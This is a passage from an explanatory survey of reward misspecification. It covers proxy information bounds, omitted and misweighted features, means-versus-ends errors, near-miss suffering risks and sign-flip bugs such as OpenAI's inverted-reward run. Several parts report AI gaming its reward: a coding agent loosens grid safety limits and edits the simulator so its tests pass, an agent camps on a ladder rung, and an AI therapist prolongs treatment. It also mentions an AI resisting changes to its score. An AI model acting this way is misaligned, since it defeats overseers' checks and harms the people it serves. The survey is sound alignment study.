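The theorem assumes that true values are independent across outcomes, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But human values for similar outcomes are related. Two software logs that differ by one character are almost always equally good, and people who dislike one train crash will dislike others. At a junction with 20 switches, one rule against collisions covers a large share of the roughly one million possible settings. If every setting had an independent value, people would need to learn about each one separately, and no reward model could generalise from its training examples.

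If human values have a short complete description, a proxy needs only as many bits as that description to contain all the information about them, however many outcomes there are. The theorem can't rule this out, because it assumes that values have no such description. It also assumes that true value is independent of what the AI can bring about. This could fail too, for example if harmful outcomes tend to be easier to reach than good ones.

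Marklund and colleagues accept that assuming independence is a limitation, and they prove a second theorem that partly relaxes the assumption. They divide outcomes into cells that the AI knows in advance. Outcomes in the same cell share a true value, while different cells remain independent. The formula stays the same, except that a now stands for the highest attainability of any cell, where a cell's attainability is the chance that a capable AI could bring about some outcome in it.

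For example, suppose one cell contains every future in which a power grid runs normally, and a capable AI could bring about such a future half the time. With the same threshold and baseline as before, the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to fewer than five.

Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation probably won't help much here, because they expect that an AI that can bring about one outcome can usually bring about similar ones too. In the extreme case, each policy leads to one definite outcome, and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then exactly as hard to attain as any single outcome in it, so the requirement stays in the millions or billions.

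The conclusion depends heavily on this step, which is plausible for cells of nearly identical records but not for broad categories such as "the grid runs normally". An AI may be unable to produce one particular normal day but easily able to produce some normal day. However, knowing that everything in a broad category is equally good already requires a lot of knowledge about human values, and the theorem doesn't include the effort of acquiring it. The requirement for a real AI therefore depends on how much of this knowledge it has already learned, for instance from human writing, which is also outside the theorem's scope.

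Marklund and colleagues also describe how a proxy for managing a power grid could fail. The proxy rewards a coding agent for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and changes the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who foresaw this could change the proxy to prevent it, but Marklund and colleagues worry that there are too many possible failures for anyone to list in advance.

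### Learning preferences along the way

Much of the harm in this model comes from fixing the proxy before anyone knows what will be attainable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI could instead keep learning what people want from feedback on its behaviour, by asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and by picking up information from its surroundings.

In the toy model, once the AI knows which of the million groups is attainable, the designer has to supply information about only that group, so the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits. But people would have to judge the proposed outcomes correctly, and the AI would have to accept corrections. Cross and colleagues warn that an AI that maximises a fixed score might try to stop people from changing that score.

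The theorem also doesn't cover many current systems. Developers often train an AI by reinforcement learning, stop early and deploy it without further training. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising its reward once deployed. Marklund and colleagues say some people worry it could still act as if it were, and leave open when this would be dangerous.

### Goldilocks' law

The same paper proves a more hopeful result about limited optimisation, called Goldilocks' law. However few bits a designer can communicate, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of optimisation pressure at which the AI does better than any policy chosen without information.

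The AI starts with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, P₀, and chooses a new mixture, P, to maximise:

λ × average proxy score − KL(P‖P₀)

Here λ sets the optimisation pressure. The solution is the same e^(kU) weighting as before, with λ replacing k and each policy's expected proxy score replacing U.

To prove the law, Marklund and colleagues use a very crude proxy, which adds random noise to a small fraction η of true value:

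U = η × V + noise

A small enough η reduces the proxy's information about true value to arbitrarily few bits. The noise is unrelated to true value, so it favours good and bad policies equally often, while the small signal always favours good ones. As λ rises from zero, average true value initially increases at a rate of η times the average variance of true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive as long as some of those policies can turn out better than others, so a little optimisation then helps on average.

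The gain may be very small. If the starting policies' true values have a standard deviation of 0.1 and η is 0.1, average true value initially rises by only 0.001 for each unit of λ. The law also doesn't provide a way to find the right λ, and true value can keep rising for some time before it falls, as it does on the railway.

Goldilocks' law establishes that some crude proxy works, but not that all of them do. The proof uses a proxy whose errors are pure noise. If a designer's mistakes made the proxy negatively correlated with true value among the starting policies, even the slightest optimisation would do harm.

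## Which small differences in values do the most harm?

The proof of Goldilocks' law uses a proxy whose errors are random noise, but designers' mistakes are usually more systematic. Designers leave things out, weigh them wrongly, forget that people can have too much of one good thing and too little of another, or reward a step towards a goal as if it were the goal. Mistakes that look equally small can differ enormously in how much harm they do. The harm depends mostly on which tradeoffs the AI makes once it can no longer improve everything at once.

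### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) studies the tradeoffs an AI makes when it optimises a subset proxy, which leaves out some of the features of an outcome that people value. In the model, people want more of every feature. Each feature has a lowest possible level and uses up limited resources, so eventually the AI can raise one only by lowering another.

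Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove that if the AI settles on a final outcome, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest level. If one were above that level, the AI could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, and get a better score. This happens however much people care about the missing feature, because the AI will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in its proxy score.

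Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. People value four features equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four levels can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises these two, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The system starts with a lot of diversity and well-being, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that whichever two features the proxy includes, people eventually end up worse off than at the start.

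The size of the loss depends on how much the proxy leaves out. If no feature can fall below zero, the final results are:

| Features in the proxy | Final true value | Share of the best possible | Correlation with true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 71% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 87% | 0.87 |
| 4 | 20 | 100% | 1 |

The correlations assume a reference distribution in which the four features vary independently and by the same amount. They equal the shares of the best possible value that the proxies keep, so here correlation exactly predicts the result of unlimited optimisation. A proxy that left out one feature in 100 would keep 99.5% of the best possible value. Leaving out a feature loses so little only because the other features can make up for it. In Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, the outcome is bleak because nothing else makes up for the missing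 variety.

The result also depends on the assumption that every feature costs resources. If healthier communities brought in more revenue, an AI that maximised revenue would have a reason to look after them, and well-being might not fall to its minimum.

### When does an omission cause active harm?

An AI can drive a feature to its minimum without making people worse off. Suppose true value is x + 2y, neither feature can go below zero, and x + y can't exceed 5. An AI that maximises y alone sets x to zero and y to 5, which also maximises true value.

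Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition for severe harm: for any level of true value, the feasible outcomes at least that good must form a compact set when the lower limits on features are ignored. Roughly, this means that a big enough change in any direction makes the outcome either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when every subset proxy can push true value arbitrarily low, provided that some missing feature can itself fall low enough. Diminishing returns and rising resource requirements both tend to satisfy the condition.

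Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that the condition is both too weak and too strong. He considers two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y), whose sum is the true value. Neither can go below zero, and the limit on resources is:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best outcome has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose that an AI starts with both at 3 and maximises x alone. If it doesn't waste resources, it passes through these stages:

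| x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the AI uses spare resources, and people benefit. Then it begins to reduce y to increase x, and each further gain in x requires a larger cut in y. The final value of 4.25 is well below the starting value of 6. But if both features had started at 2, the starting value would have been 4, and the same outcome would have been a small improvement.

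The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it is too weak to determine whether people end up worse off. The theorem guarantees harm only if y can fall far enough, and here the limit at zero prevents that. If y could fall to −10, the AI would finish with a true value of about −5.7.

The condition is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, if we pass the sum x + y through an S-shaped curve that keeps true value between 0 and 1, the ranking of outcomes and the AI's behaviour stay the same, but the condition no longer holds.

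Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in every outcome with the highest possible true value, at least one of the missing features is above its minimum. An AI that optimises the proxy without limit then falls short of the best outcome.
- Actual Balance: at least one missing feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible outcome that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today's. Unlimited optimisation then leaves people worse off than they are now.

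Both conditions handle the example correctly. Minimal Balance holds wherever the AI starts. Actual Balance holds if both features start at 3, but not if they start at 2. Actual Balance is easier to satisfy when the present is already good, because people have more to lose.

These conditions are more accurate, but they explain less about why harm occurs. Once we know that the AI will minimise a feature, assuming Actual Balance is almost the same as assuming that the result is harmful. It is then an empirical question whether the proxy omits something people couldn't bear to lose, whatever they got in return. Neth thinks this is plausible when the missing features contribute significantly to value.

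The conditions also depend only on how outcomes rank, so they can't measure how large the harm is. On the S-shaped scale, the outcome scores 0.998 at the start and 0.986 after the AI has finished. Actual Balance still holds, but the loss is only about 1%. To measure the harm, Neth defines two kinds of proxy loss, which compare the final outcome with the best possible one and with the starting point. On the original scale, starting with both features at 3, these losses are 2.40 and 1.75.

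### Choosing what to leave out

Designers who can't include every feature in a proxy can still choose which ones to leave out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true value gained from a slight increase in it, divided by the resources the increase takes. They prove that optimising a proxy made up of the currently most sensitive features increases true value for a while, provided the AI doesn't waste resources.

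But sensitivities change as the AI works. In Neth's example, x and y are equally sensitive when both are 3. When x is 4 and y is 2, a small increase in x takes four times as many resources as the same increase in y, so y is the better feature to include in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore suggest that people keep updating the proxy. They prove that the AI eventually reaches the best possible outcome if it also holds every missing feature constant and people always give it the most and least sensitive features to trade off.

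Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature and its effect on true value, when they used a proxy because measurement was difficult. He considers a less demanding approach, in which people only need to notice when things start getting worse and stop the AI. This avoids prolonged harm but doesn't guarantee an improvement, and people may notice too late if the damage is delayed or affects something they don't measure.

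### Wrong weights

A proxy that includes every feature people value can still be unsafe. Cross and colleagues study tradeoff proxies, which increase with every feature people value but can weigh them differently than people do. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where no feature can increase without another decreasing. Their main result is that, if the possible levels of the features are bounded, optimising some tradeoff proxy leads to a true value of η or less exactly when some outcome on this frontier has a true value that low.

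The result holds because every point on the frontier is the peak of some tradeoff proxy. If two positive features, a and b, can add up to at most 1, then 0.3 ln a + 0.7 ln b is highest when a is 0.3 and b is 0.7. Changing the weights can move the peak to any other positive a and b that add up to 1.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that runs a restaurant and optimises for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It has accurate data on both. With better ingredients, it can serve fewer but more satisfying meals. The owners may want a compromise, but a proxy that trades off the two goals differently can score highest when the AI serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

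This is still a better guarantee than agreement on almost every outcome, which allows the proxy to rate the worst outcome highest. A tradeoff proxy can't prefer a train crash to a safe journey if the crash is worse for both speed and safety. Optimising a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst outcome only if that outcome is on the frontier, meaning that no other feasible outcome has more of one feature and at least as much of every other. Cross and colleagues show that this can happen when the feasible outcomes form a diamond shape, but they consider such shapes unnatural.

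The theorem puts no limit on how wrong the weights are, so we can't infer much from it about small mistakes. When true value and the proxy are both weighted sums of features, small mistakes in the weights do little harm. Suppose that every feature runs from 0 to 1 and the proxy's weights are wrong by δ₁, δ₂, …. The proxy's error can differ between any two outcomes by at most |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …, so even unlimited optimisation can't lose more true value than that.

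Larger mistakes lose more value, and how much more depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose the true value is 2a + b but the AI maximises a proxy, a + 2b. If a² + b² can't exceed 1, the frontier is part of a circle and the AI achieves 80% of the best possible true value. This equals the correlation between the two scores when a and b vary independently with equal variance, as in the recommendation example. If instead a + b can't exceed 1, the frontier is a straight line, and the AI puts everything into b and achieves 50%.

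Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, makes a similar point about a range of conflicting goals. A small error in the weights moves the outcome only slightly when the frontier is rounded, but can send it from one end to the other when the frontier is flat. Such a jump doesn't always do much harm. Suppose that a + b can't exceed 1, true value is 0.51a + 0.49b and the proxy is 0.49a + 0.51b. The AI puts everything into b instead of a, yet true value falls only from 0.51 to 0.49. Putting everything into b would do much more harm if people needed some of both.

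### Wrong curvature

The most damaging mistake of this kind is to treat two things as interchangeable when people need both. Suppose true value is √(ab), where a is friendship and b is fun, and a + b can't exceed 1. An even split is best and gives a true value of 0.5. If either feature falls to zero, true value does too, however much there is of the other. The table compares four proxies. Its correlations assume that every combination of a and b between 0 and 1 is equally common.

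| Proxy | Correlation | AI's choice of a and b | Share of best true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6a + 0.4b | 0.93 | 1 and 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 ln a + 0.5 ln b | 0.91 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln b | 0.90 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 98% |
| 0.9 ln a + 0.1 ln b | 0.71 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 60% |

The proxy with the highest correlation leads to the worst outcome. It treats a unit of friendship as always worth 1.5 units of fun, so the AI gives up all the fun. The second proxy is the logarithm of true value, so it ranks every outcome correctly, but its correlation is lower. The last proxy has badly wrong weights and the lowest correlation, but optimising it still achieves 60% of the best possible value.

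The logarithmic proxies lose correlation because they fall without limit as either feature approaches zero, while true value only falls to zero. These errors are large but harmless, since they make bad outcomes score even lower. The first proxy's error is dangerous because it gives a high score to outcomes with plenty of friendship and no fun.

The correlations also come from the wrong outcomes. Half of the combinations exceed the budget, and across the full set, every proxy gives a higher score to more of both features. But once the AI has used up the budget, only the tradeoff between the features matters.

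| Outcomes used to measure correlation | 0.6a + 0.4b | 0.9 ln a + 0.1 ln b |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Affordable combinations | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Combinations that use the whole budget | 0 | 0.48 |

Limited optimisation of the first proxy still helps. Random feasible outcomes have an average true value of 0.26, and keeping the top third by proxy score raises this to 0.36. Keeping only the top 1 in 100 lowers it to 0.21, which is worse than not optimising, and keeping only the top one in a million lowers it to 0.02. Unlimited optimisation of the last proxy gives 0.30, slightly better than a random choice.

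The first and third proxies have the same weights, so the damage comes from combining slightly wrong weights with the wrong curvature. Proxies of the form 0.6a^p + 0.4b^p show what happens between these two cases. When p is 1, the proxy has no diminishing returns, and a smaller p means that returns diminish faster. The AI chooses:

a/b = (0.6/0.4)^(1/(1 − p))

| p | AI's choice of a and b | Share of best true value |
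|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 26% |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0% |

As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and magnifies any mistake in the weights. The proxy needs substantial curvature, though not exactly the right amount. A comment on *When Goodharting is optimal* suggests that the wrong rate of diminishing returns could cause a milder version of the same problem.

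Ordinary experience may not reveal the mistake. Starting from an even split, moving 0.01 from fun to friendship lowers true value by only 0.02%. Someone who had seen only changes this small could easily conclude that people are happy to exchange one for the other. But moving all the fun into friendship, a change 50 times as large, destroys all of the true value.

### Diminishing returns and the fear of Goodhart

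Armstrong thinks this explains much of the fear of Goodhart's law. He imagines a robot that can stand on a left square or a right square. It is 50.1% sure that people want it on the left and 49.9% sure they want it on the right, and it can't learn more. If every turn on the correct square is worth the same, the robot should go left and stay there forever. Before knowing which goal would turn out to be more likely, a supporter of either one would have agreed to this policy, since moving back and forth wastes time, even though the policy looks like an extreme response to a tiny difference in probability.

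The robot's best strategy changes if returns diminish. Armstrong makes the next turn on a square worth 1/(ln n + 1) after n turns there, so the robot should keep returning to both squares, even if one goal is much more likely. If the left goal is 90% likely and the right goal 10%, a first turn on the right becomes worth more than another on the left after about 3,000 turns on the left, ignoring travel time.

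Armstrong argues that human values are more like the second case. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't as good as one with both. Small gains and losses that cancel out now would typically leave the world much worse off if each became a million times larger.

He concludes that people needn't be unduly afraid of Goodhart effects if the AI weighs all the plausible goals by their probability, gives the right goal a fair probability, puts the goals on comparable scales, and accounts for diminishing returns. He considers the second condition the hardest to meet, because a learning process that favours simple goals may give human values too low a probability or leave them out altogether. In the √(ab) example, an AI that considered only weighted sums of a and b would never find the right goal, however much data it learned from.

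A companion post, *All I know is Goodhart*, points out that people know something about how a proxy is likely to be wrong. Suppose a proxy counts pieces of metal. The true goal could be the number of real nails, or twice the number of pieces minus the number of real nails. The proxy is the average of these two goals, but nobody would seriously propose the second as a human goal. An AI could use this knowledge to be more cautious about its proxy.

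### Valuing means as ends

An AI can also go wrong by valuing something that people want only because it leads to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook more vegetables. If she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

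The same three researchers who calculated how much information a safe proxy needs show here that even a slight confusion of means and ends can ruin the result. Their example has three states:

| State | True reward per step | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | An AI that tries to move on succeeds with probability ε |
| Means | −1 | The AI can stay or move on to the end |
| End | M | The AI returns to the common state |

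The aim is to maximise the average reward per step. Suppose that M is 1,000 and ε is 1 in 100. An AI that always moves on completes a cycle in an average of 102 steps and earns 999 points, or about 9.8 per step. The worst policy is to stay at the means forever, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy consists of 98% true reward and 2% long-run value, which measures how good a state is as a starting point for future rewards. The means has a high long-run value because the end comes next, so the proxy gives it about 18.6 points instead of −1. The reward for the end barely changes. An AI would average about 10 proxy points per step by completing the cycle, but about 18.6 by staying at the means, so it stays there forever.

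This proxy has a correlation of 0.9998 with the true reward over the states that the best policy visits. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs however small the share of long-run value in the proxy, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers above, a share of just over 1% is enough. In general, when M is large and ε is small, the share needed is roughly ε + 1/M.

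This is consistent with the guarantee for uniform closeness. The proxy's largest error is about 20 points, which is small compared with the 1,000 points for reaching the end. But the AI can reach the end so rarely that no policy averages more than 9.8 points, and the error is about twice that. A proxy's error is therefore reassuring only if it is small compared with the differences between what the AI's possible policies can achieve. The failure is also milder than "worst possible" suggests, since staying at the means is only one point per step worse than doing nothing. Most of the loss is the benefit people would have got from reaching the end.

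According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when the AI can't often reach the most rewarding states but can easily stay in, or return to, states that are valuable only as steps towards them. Rewarding progress avoids this problem if the AI loses the same points when it goes back, because it then earns nothing by waiting or going in circles.

Common training methods can produce this error because people judge behaviour partly by where it is leading. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a robot that has to reach treasure in the corner of a grid. The usual method assumes that people have no preference between two clips if the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either. But people are likely to prefer the clip where it moves closer, so the method learns to reward being near the treasure. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by long-run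 value alone, this method learns long-run value as the reward, even with unlimited data. Van Roy describes an alternative that uses the same choices to learn rewards and long-run value separately. But separating them perfectly may be too difficult, and the three-state example shows that even slight confusion between them can cause harm.

Their theorems about severe failure cover only this example, but similar behaviour has occurred in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An AI trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward model gave it points for being close to success.

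Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, and then for longer. If the AI learned its reward function from transcripts of good sessions, it might assign reward to each short period of resistance. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever than by helping the patient recover. A well-meaning company would notice and correct this, but the AI might then get stuck on another step of the treatment.

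## Can nearly right values be worse than unrelated ones?

Some researchers worry about mistakes in which an AI with almost the right values does more harm than one whose values have nothing to do with people. These would be worse than the mistake of an AI therapist that repeats one exercise forever, which wastes its patients' time but doesn't optimise for their distress. If such harmful mistakes are likely enough, harm won't fall steadily as an AI's values get closer to ours, and could rise at first and fall only once the match is very good.

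Brian Tomasik sets out the argument in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence*, an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He contrasts a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, with a "near miss", an AI with almost human values. The paperclip maximiser might kill everyone, but its goal doesn't include creating minds. The near miss might create a great many minds but get some detail wrong, so that their lives are bad.

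### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on four claims:

- An AI whose goal has nothing to do with minds creates little suffering.
- An AI whose goal concerns minds creates a great many of them.
- A small mistake in that goal can make their lives bad.
- Bringing an AI's values closer to ours makes such mistakes more likely, by enough to outweigh the better chance of success.

An indifferent AI could still create a lot of suffering. Lukas Gloor argues in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018) that almost any ambitious goal takes resources and computation. An indifferent AI might run huge numbers of sentient programs as workers, simulate the history of evolution for research, or get into conflicts with other AIs. It would accept any amount of suffering for the slightest benefit to its goal, whereas a compassionate AI would run fewer or less detailed simulations.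 *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) therefore treats superintelligent AI as both a danger and a possible remedy.

MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, lists three conditions an AI takeover would have to meet to involve no astronomical suffering. The AI must have little or no interest in consciousness for its own sake, little use for it as a means, and no need to deal with other agents who care about suffering. Gloor's examples show how an indifferent AI could fail the last two conditions. Whether simulated minds could suffer is controversial, but Gloor argues that even a 5% chance would matter a great deal at this scale.

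An AI with some concern for minds may still be willing to make them suffer. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016), a report on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, describes an AI that maximises happiness minus suffering. If simulations of happiness are valuable enough, the AI might build them as recklessly as a paperclip maximiser would make paperclips, and tolerate the suffering this causes.

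### How a small mistake could create many bad lives

In one of Tomasik's examples, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the minds it creates have severe depression, anxiety or other illnesses.

A simple calculation shows how optimisation could find such a mistake. Suppose true value is the total welfare of all minds, and an AI with 100 units of resources can build two types of mind.

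| Type of mind | Cost of each | True welfare of each | AI's estimate | Number it can build | True total | AI's estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well made | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cheap | 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 100 | −20 | 20 |

The AI builds 100 poorly made minds, with a total true value of −20. A paperclip maximiser that builds no minds scores 0, and an AI with exactly the right values scores 10. If the first AI had overrated each poorly made mind by less than 0.3, it would have built well-made ones instead and done no harm.

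The guarantee for uniform closeness gives no protection here, because across 100 minds an error of 0.4 grows to 40, which is more than the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

More compassionate values could make the result worse. Tomasik estimates from neuron counts that an AI might simulate about 28 cows with the resources needed to simulate one human. An AI that values a cow at more than 1/28 of a human would then prefer to simulate cows. If the simulated minds ended up suffering, there would be more suffering than if the AI had simulated humans, by the standards of the people who had argued for caring about cows.

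Still, Tomasik doubts that near misses are generally worse than paperclip maximisers. An AI with almost human values might avoid the worst kinds of agony, which a paperclip maximiser would allow if that served its goal. Other near misses might misunderstand sentience and create fewer minds than an AI with exactly human values would.

The values people give the AI could also be mistaken. Leighton and Veldran (2026) argue in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that aligning AI with society's current values could preserve society's moral blind spots and even lock them in. For example, people might permanently define suffering in a way that ignores simple digital minds. Gloor notes that an AI with random goals would ignore these minds too, but one with human values is more likely to create them. Matching the AI more closely to the values people gave it wouldn't help, because it would have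 made no mistake by those values.

### Does better alignment make near misses more likely?

Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and peaks somewhere in between. With no research on aligning AI with human values, there is almost no risk of narrowly missing those values, because nobody is aiming at them. Perfect research would also eliminate the risk, because nobody would miss. Between these extremes, more research raises the risk up to a peak and then lowers it.

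The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives a similar reason to doubt that alignment research reliably reduces s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. But nobody knows where the peak is, and the curve leaves out the suffering that indifferent AIs might cause. Total suffering could therefore fall even while near misses become more common.

Developers already train AI systems on human judgements and human writing. If powerful systems will have roughly human-like goals anyway, the choice is between a rough match to human values and a close one, so a system with an unrelated goal, such as maximising paperclips, is the wrong comparison.

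### Reversing the sign

The most extreme near miss is an AI that represents human values, V, perfectly except for a flipped sign. It would maximise −V, which Marklund and colleagues note is typically far worse than maximising an unrelated reward.

| What the AI maximises | Setting it chooses | True value |
|---|---|---|
| True value | Both trains go straight | 0.9 |
| An unrelated score | Any of the four, with equal probability | 0.5 on average |
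| Minus the proxy that overrates crashes | Only train 1 turns | 0.4 |
| Minus true value | Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 |

If a sign error makes an AI minimise its objective instead of maximising it, an accurate description of human values does more harm than a faulty proxy, because the AI uses that description to find the outcomes people want least.

The code for a reversed goal may differ from the original by only one character, but the correlation between the two goals is −1. The example therefore shows that a small fault could turn a design with a correlation near 1 into one with a correlation near −1. It doesn't show that a proxy with a high correlation is dangerous.

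This possibility alone doesn't make a worse proxy preferable. In the normal case, suppose that a proxy has correlation ρ with true value, that its sign is reversed with probability f, and that the AI picks the option with the highest score, u. Then:

expected v = (1 − 2f) × ρ × u

If a reversal is less than 50% likely, a higher correlation still gives a better result on average. The near-miss argument therefore holds only if the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit.

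### The sign-flip accident

A sign error of this kind has happened on a small scale at OpenAI. One task in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) was to train a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. A reward model learned from people's ratings, and a KL penalty kept the language model close to natural text. Then a code change introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

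Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually produce incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The penalty is part of the quantity that training maximises, so the two reversals presumably cancelled out and the penalty still worked as intended. The model kept writing natural language while optimising for the lowest ratings. The instructions told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was.

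The team was asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which workers can pull to stop the production line. With such a mechanism, anyone rating the text could have halted the training.

The accident is good evidence that one fault can reverse an AI's goal while leaving its abilities intact. It is much weaker evidence about the danger from powerful systems, because the harm was limited to unpleasant text and anyone who read the output could see something was wrong.

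Tomasik gives a human example from Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email sent to its chairman, John Podesta. One of them, Charles Delavan, replied that it was "a legitimate email". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The mistake gave hackers access to Podesta's account, whereas a meaningless reply would have done no harm.

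### Keeping away from outcomes worse than extinction

In the OpenAI accident, the reversed model learned to produce the text that the instruction identified as the worst. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an Arbital entry, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes a principle to prevent this with the worst outcomes of all: no small fault should be able to make an AI cause a "hyperexistential" outcome. He means an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

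An AI with an exact description, V, of human values violates this principle even when it is working correctly, because a single fault could make it maximise −V. Having the right values could also attract extortion attempts, in which other agents threaten to bring about the outcome that V ranks lowest.

Yudkowsky expects that adding a decoy to the AI's goal would not solve this problem. The decoy would make the worst possible event something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. An AI with its sign reversed would then fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But Yudkowsky thinks a capable AI would realise that the only reason anyone would produce the paper is that its own goal forbids it, so it would leave the decoy out of any successor it built.

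He prefers that early AI systems carry out limited tasks and avoid large effects on the world that their operators have not approved. These systems would never represent human values in full, and especially not the part that distinguishes death from worse fates. People labelling training examples could give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". If a fault then reversed the AI's goal, the AI would have no information about which bad outcomes were the worst.

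The drawback is that developers couldn't use early systems to learn human values in general or ask them to do whatever people would want most. A system that treats death and worse fates alike also couldn't choose the lesser evil. Developers would have to limit its optimisation, since Marklund and colleagues' bits result suggests that, without such limits, a fixed objective may need a great deal of information about human values to be safe.

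Separation doesn't prevent ordinary extinction either. Yudkowsky thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that would destroy it, so developers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other.

Language models make the proposal harder to follow because they learn from human writing, which describes in detail what people fear. Developers could still try to keep this knowledge out of the AI's objective, but Yudkowsky warns that a simple fault might lead the AI's goal back to that knowledge.

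### How unlikely must the worst mistakes be?

Most mistakes would probably be much less harmful than a reversed sign. Yudkowsky describes outcomes worse than extinction as a much smaller target than extinction, because an AI would have to aim for them specifically, while most simple goals would lead it to kill us. Gloor thinks the vast majority of flawed attempts at alignment would lead to no more suffering than a typical unaligned AI would. Many could still leave people better off. For example, a proxy might omit or misweight a few values but keep most of the benefit.

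The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that there is no direct evidence for s-risks and that most intelligent agents have reasons to pursue goals other than suffering. Developers can also guard against simple faults. Tomasik suggests error-correcting memory, sanity checks and separate teams that each specify the AI's goal.

But even a tiny chance of the worst outcome could matter, depending on how someone weighs suffering against lost happiness. Suppose an AI aimed at human values either fills the future with happiness or, because of a sign error, fills it with an equal amount of suffering. An AI with unrelated values creates neither. If suffering counts w times as much as happiness, aiming at human values has the better expected outcome when the chance of a sign error is below 1/(1 + w).

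| Weight on suffering (w) | Highest acceptable chance of a sign error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 100 | About 1% |
| 1,000 | About 0.1% |

Gloor suggests weights of around 100 or 1,000 as the point where avoiding extreme suffering becomes the main priority for the long-term future.

The threshold can be far lower for someone who cares only about suffering. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain one millionth of the maximum possible suffering. Successfully minimising suffering would remove at most that millionth, while a sign error would create the maximum. Trying to give an AI this goal would therefore increase expected suffering if the chance of a sign error were above one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and the threshold depends on the default. If an indifferent AI would create 1% of the maximum, the threshold would rise to 1%.

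Gloor thinks that, for people who prioritise preventing suffering, alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive if it pays little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if it makes a serious effort to avoid them. He favours AI systems that let people correct them, and limited systems that give people more time before anyone tries to specify human values in full. He argued in his 2016 report that preventing very bad outcomes might be much easier than getting everything right.

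## What have experiments found?

Theory can show that a near miss or a thin spike is possible, but only experiments can show how often trained systems run into such errors. Measuring the damage requires knowing the true value of each outcome, which nobody can write down for human values. Researchers get around this in two ways. Some build a small simulated world, choose a true reward for it, and train an AI on a different reward. Others work with language models and use a large reward model, known as the gold model, in place of human judges. They then train smaller reward models on the gold model's choices and use these as proxies.

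### Nine proxies in simulated worlds

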